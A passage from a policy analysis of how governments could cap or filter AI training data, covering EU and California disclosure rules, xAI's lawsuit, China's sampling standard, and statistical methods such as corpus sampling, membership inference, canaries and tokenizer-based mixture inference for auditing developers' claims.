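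The EU also lets a developer whose model passes the threshold for the most powerful class argue that the model doesn't belong there. The developer has to make the case, and the European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption. But it does invite evidence about the number of training examples and how the developer selected and processed its data. A filter could count as a safeguard or as part of that evidence, because it makes the model safer by making it less capable. A data rule that allows similar challenges should specify whether developers can cite filters as evidence.

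### Copied data and visible chips

Data is non-rival, meaning one developer's use of a corpus leaves just as much for everyone else. It is often also non-excludable, because its owner can't easily stop people from using it once it is online. Chips are both rival and excludable, since a chip training one company's model can't train another's at the same time, and its owner can restrict physical access to it.

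The difference in size between a dataset and the hardware needed to train on it is just as important for enforcement. A corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens of English takes up about 7 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100, a common AI chip, would need about 64 years to do that at the speed the European Commission assumes in its examples. A developer would need about 1,000 of them to finish in a little over three weeks.

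An inspector is therefore much more likely to find a large training run than a hidden copy of a corpus. The difficulty of finding copies is a serious objection to any rule that depends on controlling who has the data. It is a less serious objection to a rule on training runs, because a government can use compute to identify the developers training large models and then require them to account for their data. This doesn't work for fine-tuning, which can take so few chips that both the data and the training are easy to hide.

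Compute rules also have gaps. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that once a company has built a data centre, nobody has a reliable way to monitor what its chips are used for. The Center for Data Innovation says developers can use distillation to get much of a large model's ability without a large training run. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer questions, which a threshold for training compute doesn't count.

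*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying document, argues for using compute rather than data as a sign of capability. It says that performance depends more on the quality of data than on its volume, and that developers already have to track compute for other purposes, such as calculating energy use. This is a good argument against a threshold set in tokens but a weak one against a subject filter, which restricts the content of the data rather than its volume.

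Hausenloy and colleagues, who support data rules, acknowledge that if models come to need less data, someone could secretly assemble a small but dangerous dataset. Caputo warns that controlling any scarce ingredient of AI can concentrate the industry in fewer companies and make it easier for them to influence their regulator.

### The nearest laws

No law in force in October 2026 appears to cap the amount or range of training data to limit what models can do, though an obscure or unpublished national rule might. According to the Center for Data Innovation, three US states and the EU had laws on the most capable models in August 2026, and all four used compute thresholds. Other laws require developers to disclose their data sources or, in China, to check samples of their data for illegal content, but neither requirement limits what models can do.

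The EU comes closest to having such a rule. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the "quality or size of the data set" among the criteria for designating a model as one with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most powerful class. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for an overall assessment that also considers factors such as the number of users, how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. A large data set would therefore not be enough by itself for a model to be designated. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines set a token threshold or a way to score data quality.

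The Commission doesn't appear to have used the data criterion in any published decision. It has had little need to, because the law already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in the class. The criterion would matter most for a model trained with less compute than that but on unusually good data. Even then, the developer could keep training on the same data, though it would have to assess and reduce the model's risks.

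The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts or prohibits deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to more than a set volume of data about Americans. The threshold is lower for more sensitive kinds of data.

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
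| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Certain combinations of names, account numbers and other identifiers | 100,000 people |

A drafter can learn from the Justice Department's rule, which counts people or devices because they are closer to the harm than bytes. A rule on virus data could similarly count the mutations whose effects a laboratory has measured. The Justice Department also adds up deals between the same parties over 12 months, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a sale. Removing names or encrypting the data doesn't exempt a sale either.

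But the Justice Department wrote the rule to keep the data away from foreign adversaries. An American company can train a model on the same records at home without crossing any of these thresholds, so the rule is not evidence that a data limit restrains capability. It is still a useful example of how to choose units and write anti-evasion clauses.

Gupta and colleagues argue that governments could extend existing laws to training data before inventing new categories of model. Their examples are laws on classified information, personal identifiers and images of child sexual abuse. These laws cover material that is already illegal or restricted, whereas most of the biology papers removed in *Deep Ignorance* were legal to publish and read. A government would need a new law to keep such papers out of training data.

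### Who bears the cost

Much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size, so Hausenloy and colleagues would start by requiring reports only from developers who spend more than a set amount on training. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Exempting smaller developers works well for reporting but badly for a subject filter, because a small company can train a small model on dangerous data.

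A government could instead make filtering cheaper for developers. The *Deep Ignorance* filter was cheap to run, but building it took labelled examples and thousands of checked terms. If a public agency did that work once and shared the results, a small developer would only have to run the filter. Caputo similarly suggests that governments could offer testing free or at a subsidised price.

Researchers need a different kind of exemption. The European Commission set its threshold at 10²³ FLOP partly because universities and non-profits had trained many of the models below it only for research. A similar threshold wouldn't help researchers much under a rule that requires filtering by subject. To find out whether filtering works, *Deep Ignorance* had to train an unfiltered model for comparison and then try to teach the filtered models the missing biology. A strict ban would outlaw these experiments,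 which are needed to judge whether the ban is worthwhile. A permit could allow them if the researchers keep the most dangerous models secure.

Speakers of less-used languages could lose out even if the regulator counts their text fairly. A developer capped at 1.5 trillion tokens would probably drop a language with few customers before cutting back on English. Two billion tokens of Georgian would take up only 0.13 percent of that cap, so a law could exempt human-written text in languages with little of it online.

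The exemption should not extend to subject filters, or a developer could train on a dangerous virology paper in Georgian that it would have to remove in English. A filter built from English keywords would miss the Georgian paper, so someone would have to pay for keyword lists and labelled examples in each language. Otherwise, a cautious developer might leave out all the languages it couldn't filter, and people who speak them would get worse models.

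## Checking what developers declare

A regulator enforcing a limit on training data will usually start with the developer's description of the data. These descriptions are easy to check, but the ones that laws now require are mostly too general to show whether a developer has stayed under a data cap or removed a subject from the data. Reading a sample of the data reveals more, though a small sample will usually miss rare material.

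### The EU's public summary

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and open-source developers have to complete it too. Developers don't have to include documents that a model only looks up while answering, unless the model also learns from them.

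A developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion both fall in the middle band, so a regulator couldn't tell from the form that GPT-3 was under a cap of 1.5 trillion tokens and Olmo 3 was far over it. The developer also reports the size of the corpus before training starts, so text that is repeated during training is counted only once. In the Commission's earlier example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, the developer would report a corpus of 61 billion tokens, not 10 trillion.

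How much detail a developer must give about its sources depends on where the data came from. It has to name a public dataset only if that dataset makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data it used in the same medium, such as text, and can describe the rest in general terms. If the public text came to 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 300 billion. *Deep Ignorance* tried to retrain filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, a thousandth of that threshold.

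A developer has to list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it scraped itself, ranked by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A small website full of laboratory protocols could easily fall below these cutoffs. A developer that gets its web pages from Common Crawl doesn't have to list any domains, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, which requires only a name and a link.

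The template requires developers to disclose even less about data from private sources. A developer that licenses data from its owners reports only that it has done so and whether the data is text, images, audio or video. The developer names other private datasets only if their use or existence is already public. The Commission limited these disclosures to protect trade secrets, and it doesn't require developers to reveal the proportions of their data mix for the same reason.

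The part on synthetic data is more useful for a subject filter. The developer must name any general-purpose model on the market whose output it used for training, including through distillation, and give information about any other model it used this way. This is close to the record of teacher models that a rule on distillation would need, though it doesn't include how much output the developer used. But the template exempts the use of models to clean or enrich data, and a developer might argue that having a model rephrase web pages counts as cleaning.

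Developers also describe, in general terms, how they removed illegal content. This part does not cover other choices about which data to select. Most papers on dangerous viruses are legal, so developers wouldn't have to say here whether they removed them.

These gaps are less surprising because the Commission designed the summary to help copyright owners, people whose personal data may be in the corpus, researchers and business customers, none of whom needs to know whether a model could help make a weapon. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it won't check whether the developer trained on any particular work.

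### Who has published a summary

Developers have had to publish summaries since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses five published summaries. Only the summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The one for Apertus, an open model from a Swiss research group, got top marks in every category.

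Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write an adequate summary, rich companies can too, and they are right about the workload. But most of the summaries came from open-source developers, who already publish much of what they do, so the results provide little evidence of how much disclosure would harm a company that keeps its data mix secret.

As of March 2026, no training data summary had been found from any of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Only models released before the duty began have until 2027 to comply, so the extension does not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after that date.

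At that point the Commission could not enforce the duty, and Blankvoort and colleagues suspect the companies were taking advantage of this. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand corrections and impose fines. It is less clear whether these powers have changed what the largest developers publish. In late October 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) still described early compliance with the EU and Californian rules as broad and vague at best.

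### California's twelve topics

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind it, and it covers systems released since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics that a summary has to cover:

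- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data
- whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
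- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The third item seems the most relevant to enforcing a cap, but a "data point" could be a web page, a sentence or a token. A corpus of 10 billion pages at 1,000 tokens each contains 10 billion data points if each page counts as one, and 10 trillion if each token does. If a developer reports "billions of data points", a regulator has little basis for judging whether the corpus exceeds a token limit.

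The two laws overlap a good deal, but each requires some details that the other doesn't.

| | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | One of three bands for each medium | Number of data points, in ranges |
| Sources | Large public datasets and the biggest scraped domains, by name | Sources or owners, with no set level of detail |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used any |
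| Filtering | General measures against illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data |
| Penalty | Fines under the AI Act | None in the law itself |

AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so it relies on other laws for enforcement. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. He also notes that AB 2013 does not define how detailed a high-level summary has to be.

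OpenAI's disclosure shows how little detail a company may choose to give. It covers all of the company's systems together and groups their data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also gives 2018 as the approximate start of collection. Readers can't tell from this whether a model was trained on virology papers, or on how many.

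### xAI's case against disclosure

On 29 December 2025, xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013. Its arguments matter for any rule on training data, because most ways of checking compliance require a company to reveal information it would rather keep secret.

One argument is that requiring disclosure would unconstitutionally take trade secrets. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. xAI says its datasets are valuable because competitors don't know what is in them, and that even a partial list of sources would tell competitors what to collect. California replies that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

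In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described the AI industry in general without showing what was distinctive about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without suing. Sokhansanj thinks that if California accepts those summaries, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces anyone to give up secrets. He thinks xAI has a stronger case on older models, because their developers had no warning that they would have to disclose this information.

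California's defence works partly because the law requires so little disclosure. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI also complains that the law is too vague for a developer to know whether naming "the Internet" as a source is enough. If it is, xAI can comply without revealing secrets, but the public would learn almost nothing. A regulator checking a subject filter would need far more detail, so a victory for California wouldn't settle whether a government can make developers publish a full list of sources.

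xAI's other main argument is that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to speak. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on which of three tests the judges apply. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state would need a compelling reason and a law closely fitted to it. Judge Bernal used an intermediate test. California wants the most lenient one, which courts apply to factual and uncontroversial information about a product. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California, compares the summary to the list of ingredients on food.

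The comparison is reasonable for a list of sources, but xAI's argument has some support in earlier rulings. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court now hearing this case, blocked another California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. Lawfare notes that the court treated those reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. A company's views on hate speech are more contentious than the names of its datasets, though, so the judges could distinguish the two laws.

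The parties also disagree about why the public needs the information. xAI argues in its appeal that the only interest California offered the lower court was "consumer curiosity" (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). California says the summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases and limitations come from.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns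 only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions may stay open even after a ruling.

### Reporting to the regulator in confidence

A drafter can avoid part of this dispute by having developers report to a regulator instead of the public. SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Sokhansanj says such provisions reduce the risk of a successful trade-secret claim but don't eliminate it. A government trying to keep models from helping people make biological weapons could also cite a more serious interest than consumer curiosity.

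Confidential reports could be much more detailed than the EU's summary. To check a cap, the regulator needs the number of tokens at each stage, counted with an official tokenizer, and the number of passes over each dataset. To check a subject filter, it needs the complete list of sources, the models that wrote any synthetic text, the threshold for removing documents and the filter's results on labelled examples.

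The regulator should also ask for records made while the developer was choosing its data. Orr points out that developers improvise when they build a dataset but later describe the process as a series of neat steps, and that current disclosures give almost no reasons for what developers kept or removed. Suppose a company raised its filter's threshold halfway through because the filter was removing too many medical papers. A summary written at the end might give only the final threshold. Dated versions of the filter would show the change, and the regulator could then ask what else the higher threshold let through.

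### China's sampling standard

China's rules require someone to look at the data itself, not just a description of it. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document on the safety of generative AI services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and appears to keep its sample sizes and pass marks.

Human reviewers must read at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole corpus, and at least 96 percent of them must pass. Software, such as keyword lists and classifiers, must also check at least 10 percent of the corpus, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass. The reviewers look for content that the standard classes as a safety risk, including political material that is illegal in China, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A company can do the assessment itself or hire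 someone else.

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure common problems well. If 160 items in the sample (4 percent) fail, the true failure rate in the corpus is probably between 3.4 and 4.6 percent. That holds whether the corpus contains a million documents or ten billion, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

But the pass marks are far too generous for a subject filter, because a developer could meet both without removing any of the biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, the more selective filter removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents. If those were exactly the documents on the target subject, a sample of 4,000 from the unfiltered corpus would contain about 38 of them, and the corpus would pass with up to 160. The software check would cover ten percent of the corpus's 410 million documents, or 41 million. About 385,000 of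 those would be on the target subject, and the corpus would pass with up to 820,000.

### How large a sample has to be

A regulator could set a stricter pass mark, but the sample then has to be large enough to find rare documents. If a share *p* of the documents is prohibited, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 document in 100,000 is prohibited, a sample of 4,000 will contain one only about 4 percent of the time. To find the sample size that gives a 95 percent chance, set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for *n*:

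n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 documents. One person checking a document a minute would need less than two working weeks for 4,000 documents and about three years for 300,000.

By the same formula, if none of 4,000 sampled documents is prohibited, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below 3 in 4,000, or 0.075 percent. In a corpus of 410 million documents, that still allows for up to about 300,000 prohibited ones.

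A small sample can still show whether a developer has filtered at all. In the *Deep Ignorance* example, a sample of 4,000 documents from the unfiltered corpus would contain dozens on the target subject. The strictest filter left roughly 70,000 target documents among 375 million, so a sample of the same size would have about an even chance of containing any. The regulator could therefore easily catch a company that had skipped the filter, but would need to sample about 16,000 documents to have a 95 percent chance of finding any that a good filter had missed.

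Hardly any large corpus is completely free of prohibited documents, so finding one shouldn't automatically mean failure. The rule needs to allow a small rate of them, and measuring a rate takes a larger sample than finding one example. Suppose the rule allows 1 prohibited document in 100,000 and an inspector finds 3 in a sample of 300,000. The estimated rate is exactly at the limit, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per 100,000.

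A good source list can greatly reduce the number of documents an inspector has to check. Suppose all the prohibited documents come from one collection that makes up 0.1 percent of the corpus, and 1 percent of that collection is prohibited. Across the whole corpus, this is again 1 document in 100,000. But an inspector who knows to sample from that collection needs only about 300 documents for a 95 percent chance of finding a prohibited one. If a developer lists only "publicly available data" as its source, the inspector can't narrow the search this way.

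The inspector also has to decide what counts as one document. If a forum post and a 600-page textbook each count as one, they have the same chance of selection, although the textbook is far longer and might have only one dangerous chapter. Cutting the corpus into passages of equal length would solve this, as long as the rule's tolerance is also measured in passages.

Sampling raises the trade-secret problem again, because a random sample of 4,000 documents reveals each source's share of the corpus to within about 1.5 percentage points. The EU template lets companies withhold those shares. Inspectors could read the sample on the developer's premises and take away only their results.

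### Searching with a classifier

The inspector can run a classifier over the corpus and read a sample of what it flags, instead of reading documents at random. Screening the whole corpus is practical if a check that uses less compute comes first. In *Deep Ignorance*, a keyword search screened every document and only the flagged ones went on to the classifier. This filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute. China's standard allows screening to stop at 10 percent of the corpus, but there is no technical need to stop there.

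Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 1,000 prohibited ones, again 1 in 100,000. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the prohibited documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would flag 900 prohibited documents and about 1 million harmless ones. The table shows how many documents the inspector would have to read in each case for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one prohibited document.

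| What the inspector samples from | Documents | Prohibited | Number to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | 100 million | 1,000 | about 300,000 |
| Flagged documents, with 1 percent wrongly flagged | about 1 million | 900 | about 3,300 |
| Flagged documents, with 0.1 percent wrongly flagged | about 101,000 | 900 | about 335 |
| Documents that the first classifier did not flag | about 99 million | 100 | about 3 million |

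Even the cruder classifier reduces the reading by a factor of about 90. Most of the remaining reading is of wrongly flagged documents, so cutting their number to a tenth cuts the reading to about a tenth. Only about one in 1,100 documents flagged by the cruder classifier is actually prohibited, so a regulator shouldn't penalise a company on the classifier's count alone. If the law made developers delete everything flagged, they would lose a million harmless documents to remove 900 prohibited ones.

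The last row shows the more serious problem for safety. The classifier misses 100 documents, and an inspector sampling at random from what it passed would have to read about 3 million documents to find even one of them, so sampling can't be used to check for misses. A more practical test is to mix known prohibited documents into a copy of the corpus and count how many the classifier catches. This works only if the planted documents resemble the real ones, which may not have been true of the model-written test documents in Anthropic's filtering study.

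The inspector's classifier also has to differ from the developer's. If the developer has already removed everything its classifier flags, running the same classifier again will find nothing, however much it missed. This is a drawback of having a public agency supply a standard filter to every company, because the agency would need a second, secret filter for inspections, preferably trained on different examples. Even then, both filters might miss the same unusual documents, such as a paper in a language that neither handles well.

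### Whether the corpus is the one used

All of these checks examine the corpus the developer hands over. If a regulator requires a numbered list of every document and picks numbers at random, the developer can't choose the sample. But the regulator can't tell from the sample whether the list is complete.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1.5 trillion tokens and leaves 300 million tokens of virology papers off its declared list. The missing papers are 0.02 percent of the total, too little to detect with a token count that has a margin of error of a few percent. Every document the inspectors read would be genuine and harmless. The company could also wait until the inspectors had left and then fine-tune the model on the papers, which would take only a few chips.

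A signed declaration is useful because the regulator can punish a developer for a false one if an employee or a leaked file later reveals papers it left out. Declarations can also be wrong by mistake, since datasets change during a long project. No sample of documents, however large, can show that the model trained on those documents and no others. To show that, the regulator would need evidence from the training run that links the data to the finished model.

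## Checking the data from the finished model

An inspector who suspects that a declared corpus is incomplete can look for traces of other data in the finished model. These can show roughly what mix of text the model was trained on, or that its training covered a subject it shouldn't have. They are much less useful for showing whether a particular document was in the training data, and no test on the model alone can show that a document was absent.

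### Testing for one document

Membership inference means testing a finished model to estimate whether a given item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* as a way to study privacy, and showed that it could work on commercial classification models trained on hospital records.

The basic test for whether a document was in a language model's training data uses loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. A model usually predicts text it trained on slightly better than similar text it has never processed, so the inspector runs the document through the model and concludes that it was in the corpus if the loss is below some threshold. The test requires the probability the model gives to each token, which anyone with the weights can calculate but an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

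*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that the basic test produces many false positives because some text, such as a standard software licence, is easy for any model to predict. Other tests try to correct for this by comparing the model's loss on the text with a second model's loss, with the compressed size of the text, or with the loss on slightly altered versions of it. Another test uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

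Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried all five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers knew which documents were in the training data. They scored each test by the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random one from outside the training data, so a perfect test scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows two of the tests on the largest model.

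| Source of the documents | Loss alone | Loss compared with a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 0.506 | 0.559 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 0.527 | 0.555 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 0.678 | 0.559 |

No test scored above 0.6 on any source except code. The basic test was almost useless on the biomedical papers, which are the closest of the sources to what a biology filter would remove.

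Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why the tests struggled to tell training documents from outside ones. The models made only about one pass over a huge corpus, so each document had little effect on them. The outside documents also resembled the training data. On average, 41 percent of the seven-word sequences in the outside biomedical papers also appeared in the corpus. When the researchers changed a few words in training documents, the tests classified them as unseen, and often rated them less likely to be training data than documents that really were unseen. A developer could therefore hide a paper from these tests by lightly rewording it.

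### The strongest test so far

The weak results might have been due to the tests, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried one that takes much more computation in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The inspector trains many reference models of the same design as the suspect model, some with the document in their data and some without it, then checks which group the suspect model's loss on the document resembles.

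The researchers trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them for each test. When the suspect model had made one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, the scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of reference models barely raised the scores. Training the suspect model on the same text repeatedly raised them more, to 0.797 for one small model after ten passes. A developer who repeats text to get around a cap on distinct tokens therefore leaves stronger evidence of what the text was.

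In one experiment, half of the candidate documents had been in the training data. Of the 1,000 that the test ranked as most likely to have been there, 713 had been. That is better than picking at random, but an inspector who accused a developer of training on all 1,000 would be wrong about 287 of them. For a large commercial model, the inspector would also have to pay for about 128 training runs.

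Some earlier papers reported scores of around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues point out that those papers compared training documents with documents published after the model's data ended. A program can often tell the two groups apart by the events they mention. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that "blind" methods, which never use the model, can beat published tests on such comparisons. For a fairer comparison, it takes a copy of the model saved partway through training and compares text used in training just before that point with text used just after it. In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which matches the two groups of documents closely and covers post-training as well as pretraining, the best test scores only 0.68. Selected mathematical text was the easiest kind to detect.

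### A million documents

Even a test with a low error rate produces mostly false positives when few of the tested documents were used in training. Suppose a rule excludes a million biology papers, and a developer secretly trains on 1,000 of them. If the inspector's test wrongly flags 1 percent of the unused papers, it produces 9,990 false positives and at most 1,000 true ones.

| Share of the used papers that the test catches | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
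|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 9,990 | 1 in 11 |
| Half | 500 | 9,990 | 1 in 21 |
| 5.7 percent | 57 | 9,990 | 1 in 176 |

The last row is the most realistic. If the results for used and unused papers follow bell curves of equal width, a test that scores 0.7 catches about 5.7 percent of the used papers at this false-positive rate.

The total number of flags is more informative than any single flag. If the developer had used none of the papers, the inspector would expect about 10,000 flags, give or take 200. A test that caught half of the used papers would produce about 10,490, which would almost never happen by chance. The inspector could then conclude that the developer had used some of the papers, but not which ones. But this works only if the inspector knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. If the true rate were 1.05 percent, an innocent developer's model would produce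 about 10,500 flags.

### Why these tests can't prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish how often a test would wrongly conclude that a commercial model was trained on a document. That rate depends on how the model would have behaved without the document. To measure it, an inspector would have to retrain the model many times with the document left out, which is too expensive even if the developer reveals all its data and methods. Testing the model on other documents it wasn't trained on doesn't solve the problem, because those documents may be easier or harder to predict for unrelated reasons.

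Their best example is Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still predict their text better with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. Similarly, a model might predict an excluded virology paper well because it had trained on news stories about the paper.

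A developer could use this uncertainty in its defence. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an auditor who takes such a test to court, where the developer shows that the test also flags data that closely resembles the training data. The paper concludes that these tests can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but not which of them it trained on. This objection is stronger in a copyright case than under a subject filter, since a regulator may not care which of two similar virology papers a developer used. A regulator also doesn't need courtroom proof to decide which company to inspect more closely.

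### Planting random markers

Zhang and colleagues propose a test whose false-positive rate is known in advance. Before publishing a document, its owner picks a string at random from a large set of candidates and hides it in the page. This is a canary. Once the model is finished, the inspector measures its loss on every candidate and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the chosen string, that string is equally likely to have any rank, so

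chance of a rank of k or better ≤ k / N

where N is the number of candidates. If the chosen string ranks first out of 1,000, the probability of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 1,000. The inspector needs only the model's losses, and doesn't have to know anything about the rest of the corpus. The string has to be meaningless, so that nobody writes about it and the model can't learn it from other pages.

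Hausenloy and colleagues also proposed canaries, but theirs are registered strings that mark documents for honest developers to drop. A canary meant to catch a dishonest developer has to stay secret, or the developer could delete the string and keep the document. It also has to be in place before the developer collects the page, so it can't help with papers already in circulation. Routine cleaning might remove hidden text. A high rank is good evidence that a developer used the document, but a middling rank is only weak evidence that it didn't, because training on a document once often leaves no detectable trace.

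Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. An owner can watermark text by slightly favouring words from a secret random list, and the watermark can be detected in a model even if only 5 percent of its training text carries it. An inspector can also try to make the model reproduce a long, unusual passage word for word, which it would almost never do by chance. But this method would probably miss most of the documents a model trained on. Among the 713 documents that Hayes and colleagues had correctly identified, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

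### Testing a whole collection

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) reports that membership inference works on large language models only when the inspector tests many documents together. In this approach, called dataset inference, the inspector runs a membership test on every document in the suspect collection and in a similar collection that the model never trained on, then checks whether the average results differ.

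Suppose training on a document shifts its test result by a tenth of a standard deviation. The test would score only about 0.53 on single documents. But with 10,000 documents in each collection, the difference between the average results would be about seven times its standard error, far too large to be chance.

Pooling removes random noise but not bias, so the two collections must differ only in whether they were used in training. Unpublished drafts are a poor comparison for published papers because they are usually less polished. A regulator could instead release a random half of a new collection and keep the other half secret. Even then, people might quote the released half, and the model could learn from the quotations.

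A regulator may also want to know how much of a collection a developer used. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for this, which can be rearranged as

share used = (T − U) / (M − U)

T is the average result for the suspect collection, M is the average for documents known to be in the training data, and U is the average for documents known not to be. If M is 0.60, U is 0.50 and T is 0.52, the estimate is that the developer used 20 percent of the collection. If the correct value of U is 0.51, the estimate falls to 11 percent, so its accuracy depends on the comparison documents.

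Comparison documents are hard to find. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. An image generator makes altered copies of the suspect pictures, which serve as the unseen group. The method then processes the originals so that both groups contain the same artificial flaws. On most of the five image models tested, the average error was well below 10 percentage points, and on one it was 5.8. The test on that model took 42.5 minutes on one chip, while an older method would have needed more than 1,500 hours to train a single reference model.

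The method may be useful in copyright disputes, where the share of the works that a company used can matter, but it is less suited to enforcing a ban. An inspector enforcing a subject filter has to distinguish a model trained on none of the pictures from one trained on a few, and Łapacz and colleagues did not include the first case. They also tested only images, so it isn't clear how well altered copies would work for text.

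### What a tokenizer reveals

Checking a rule that limits breadth requires a test that estimates the mix of data instead of looking for particular documents. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents the most precise such test, which uses only the tokenizer and not the model itself. Companies often publish the tokenizer even for closed models so that customers can estimate their costs.

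Most tokenizers are built by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, finds the pair that occurs side by side most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token and repeats this thousands of times. An early merge might join "th" and "e". The finished tokenizer contains the merges in order, and the order depends on the text. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in code and rare in prose.

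Each merge puts a limit on the possible mix, because the merged pair must have been more common than every other pair at that step. Suppose a sample contains only English and Python, and a is the share of English. The merged pair occurs 3 times per 1,000 bytes in English and once in Python, while a rival pair occurs once in English and 4 times in Python. Then

3a + (1 − a) ≥ a + 4(1 − a)

so at least 60 percent of the sample is English. Other merges set upper limits, and thousands of them together leave little room for error. On tokenizers built from known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For five types of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 63 percent of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39 percent of GPT-4o's was in languages other than English.

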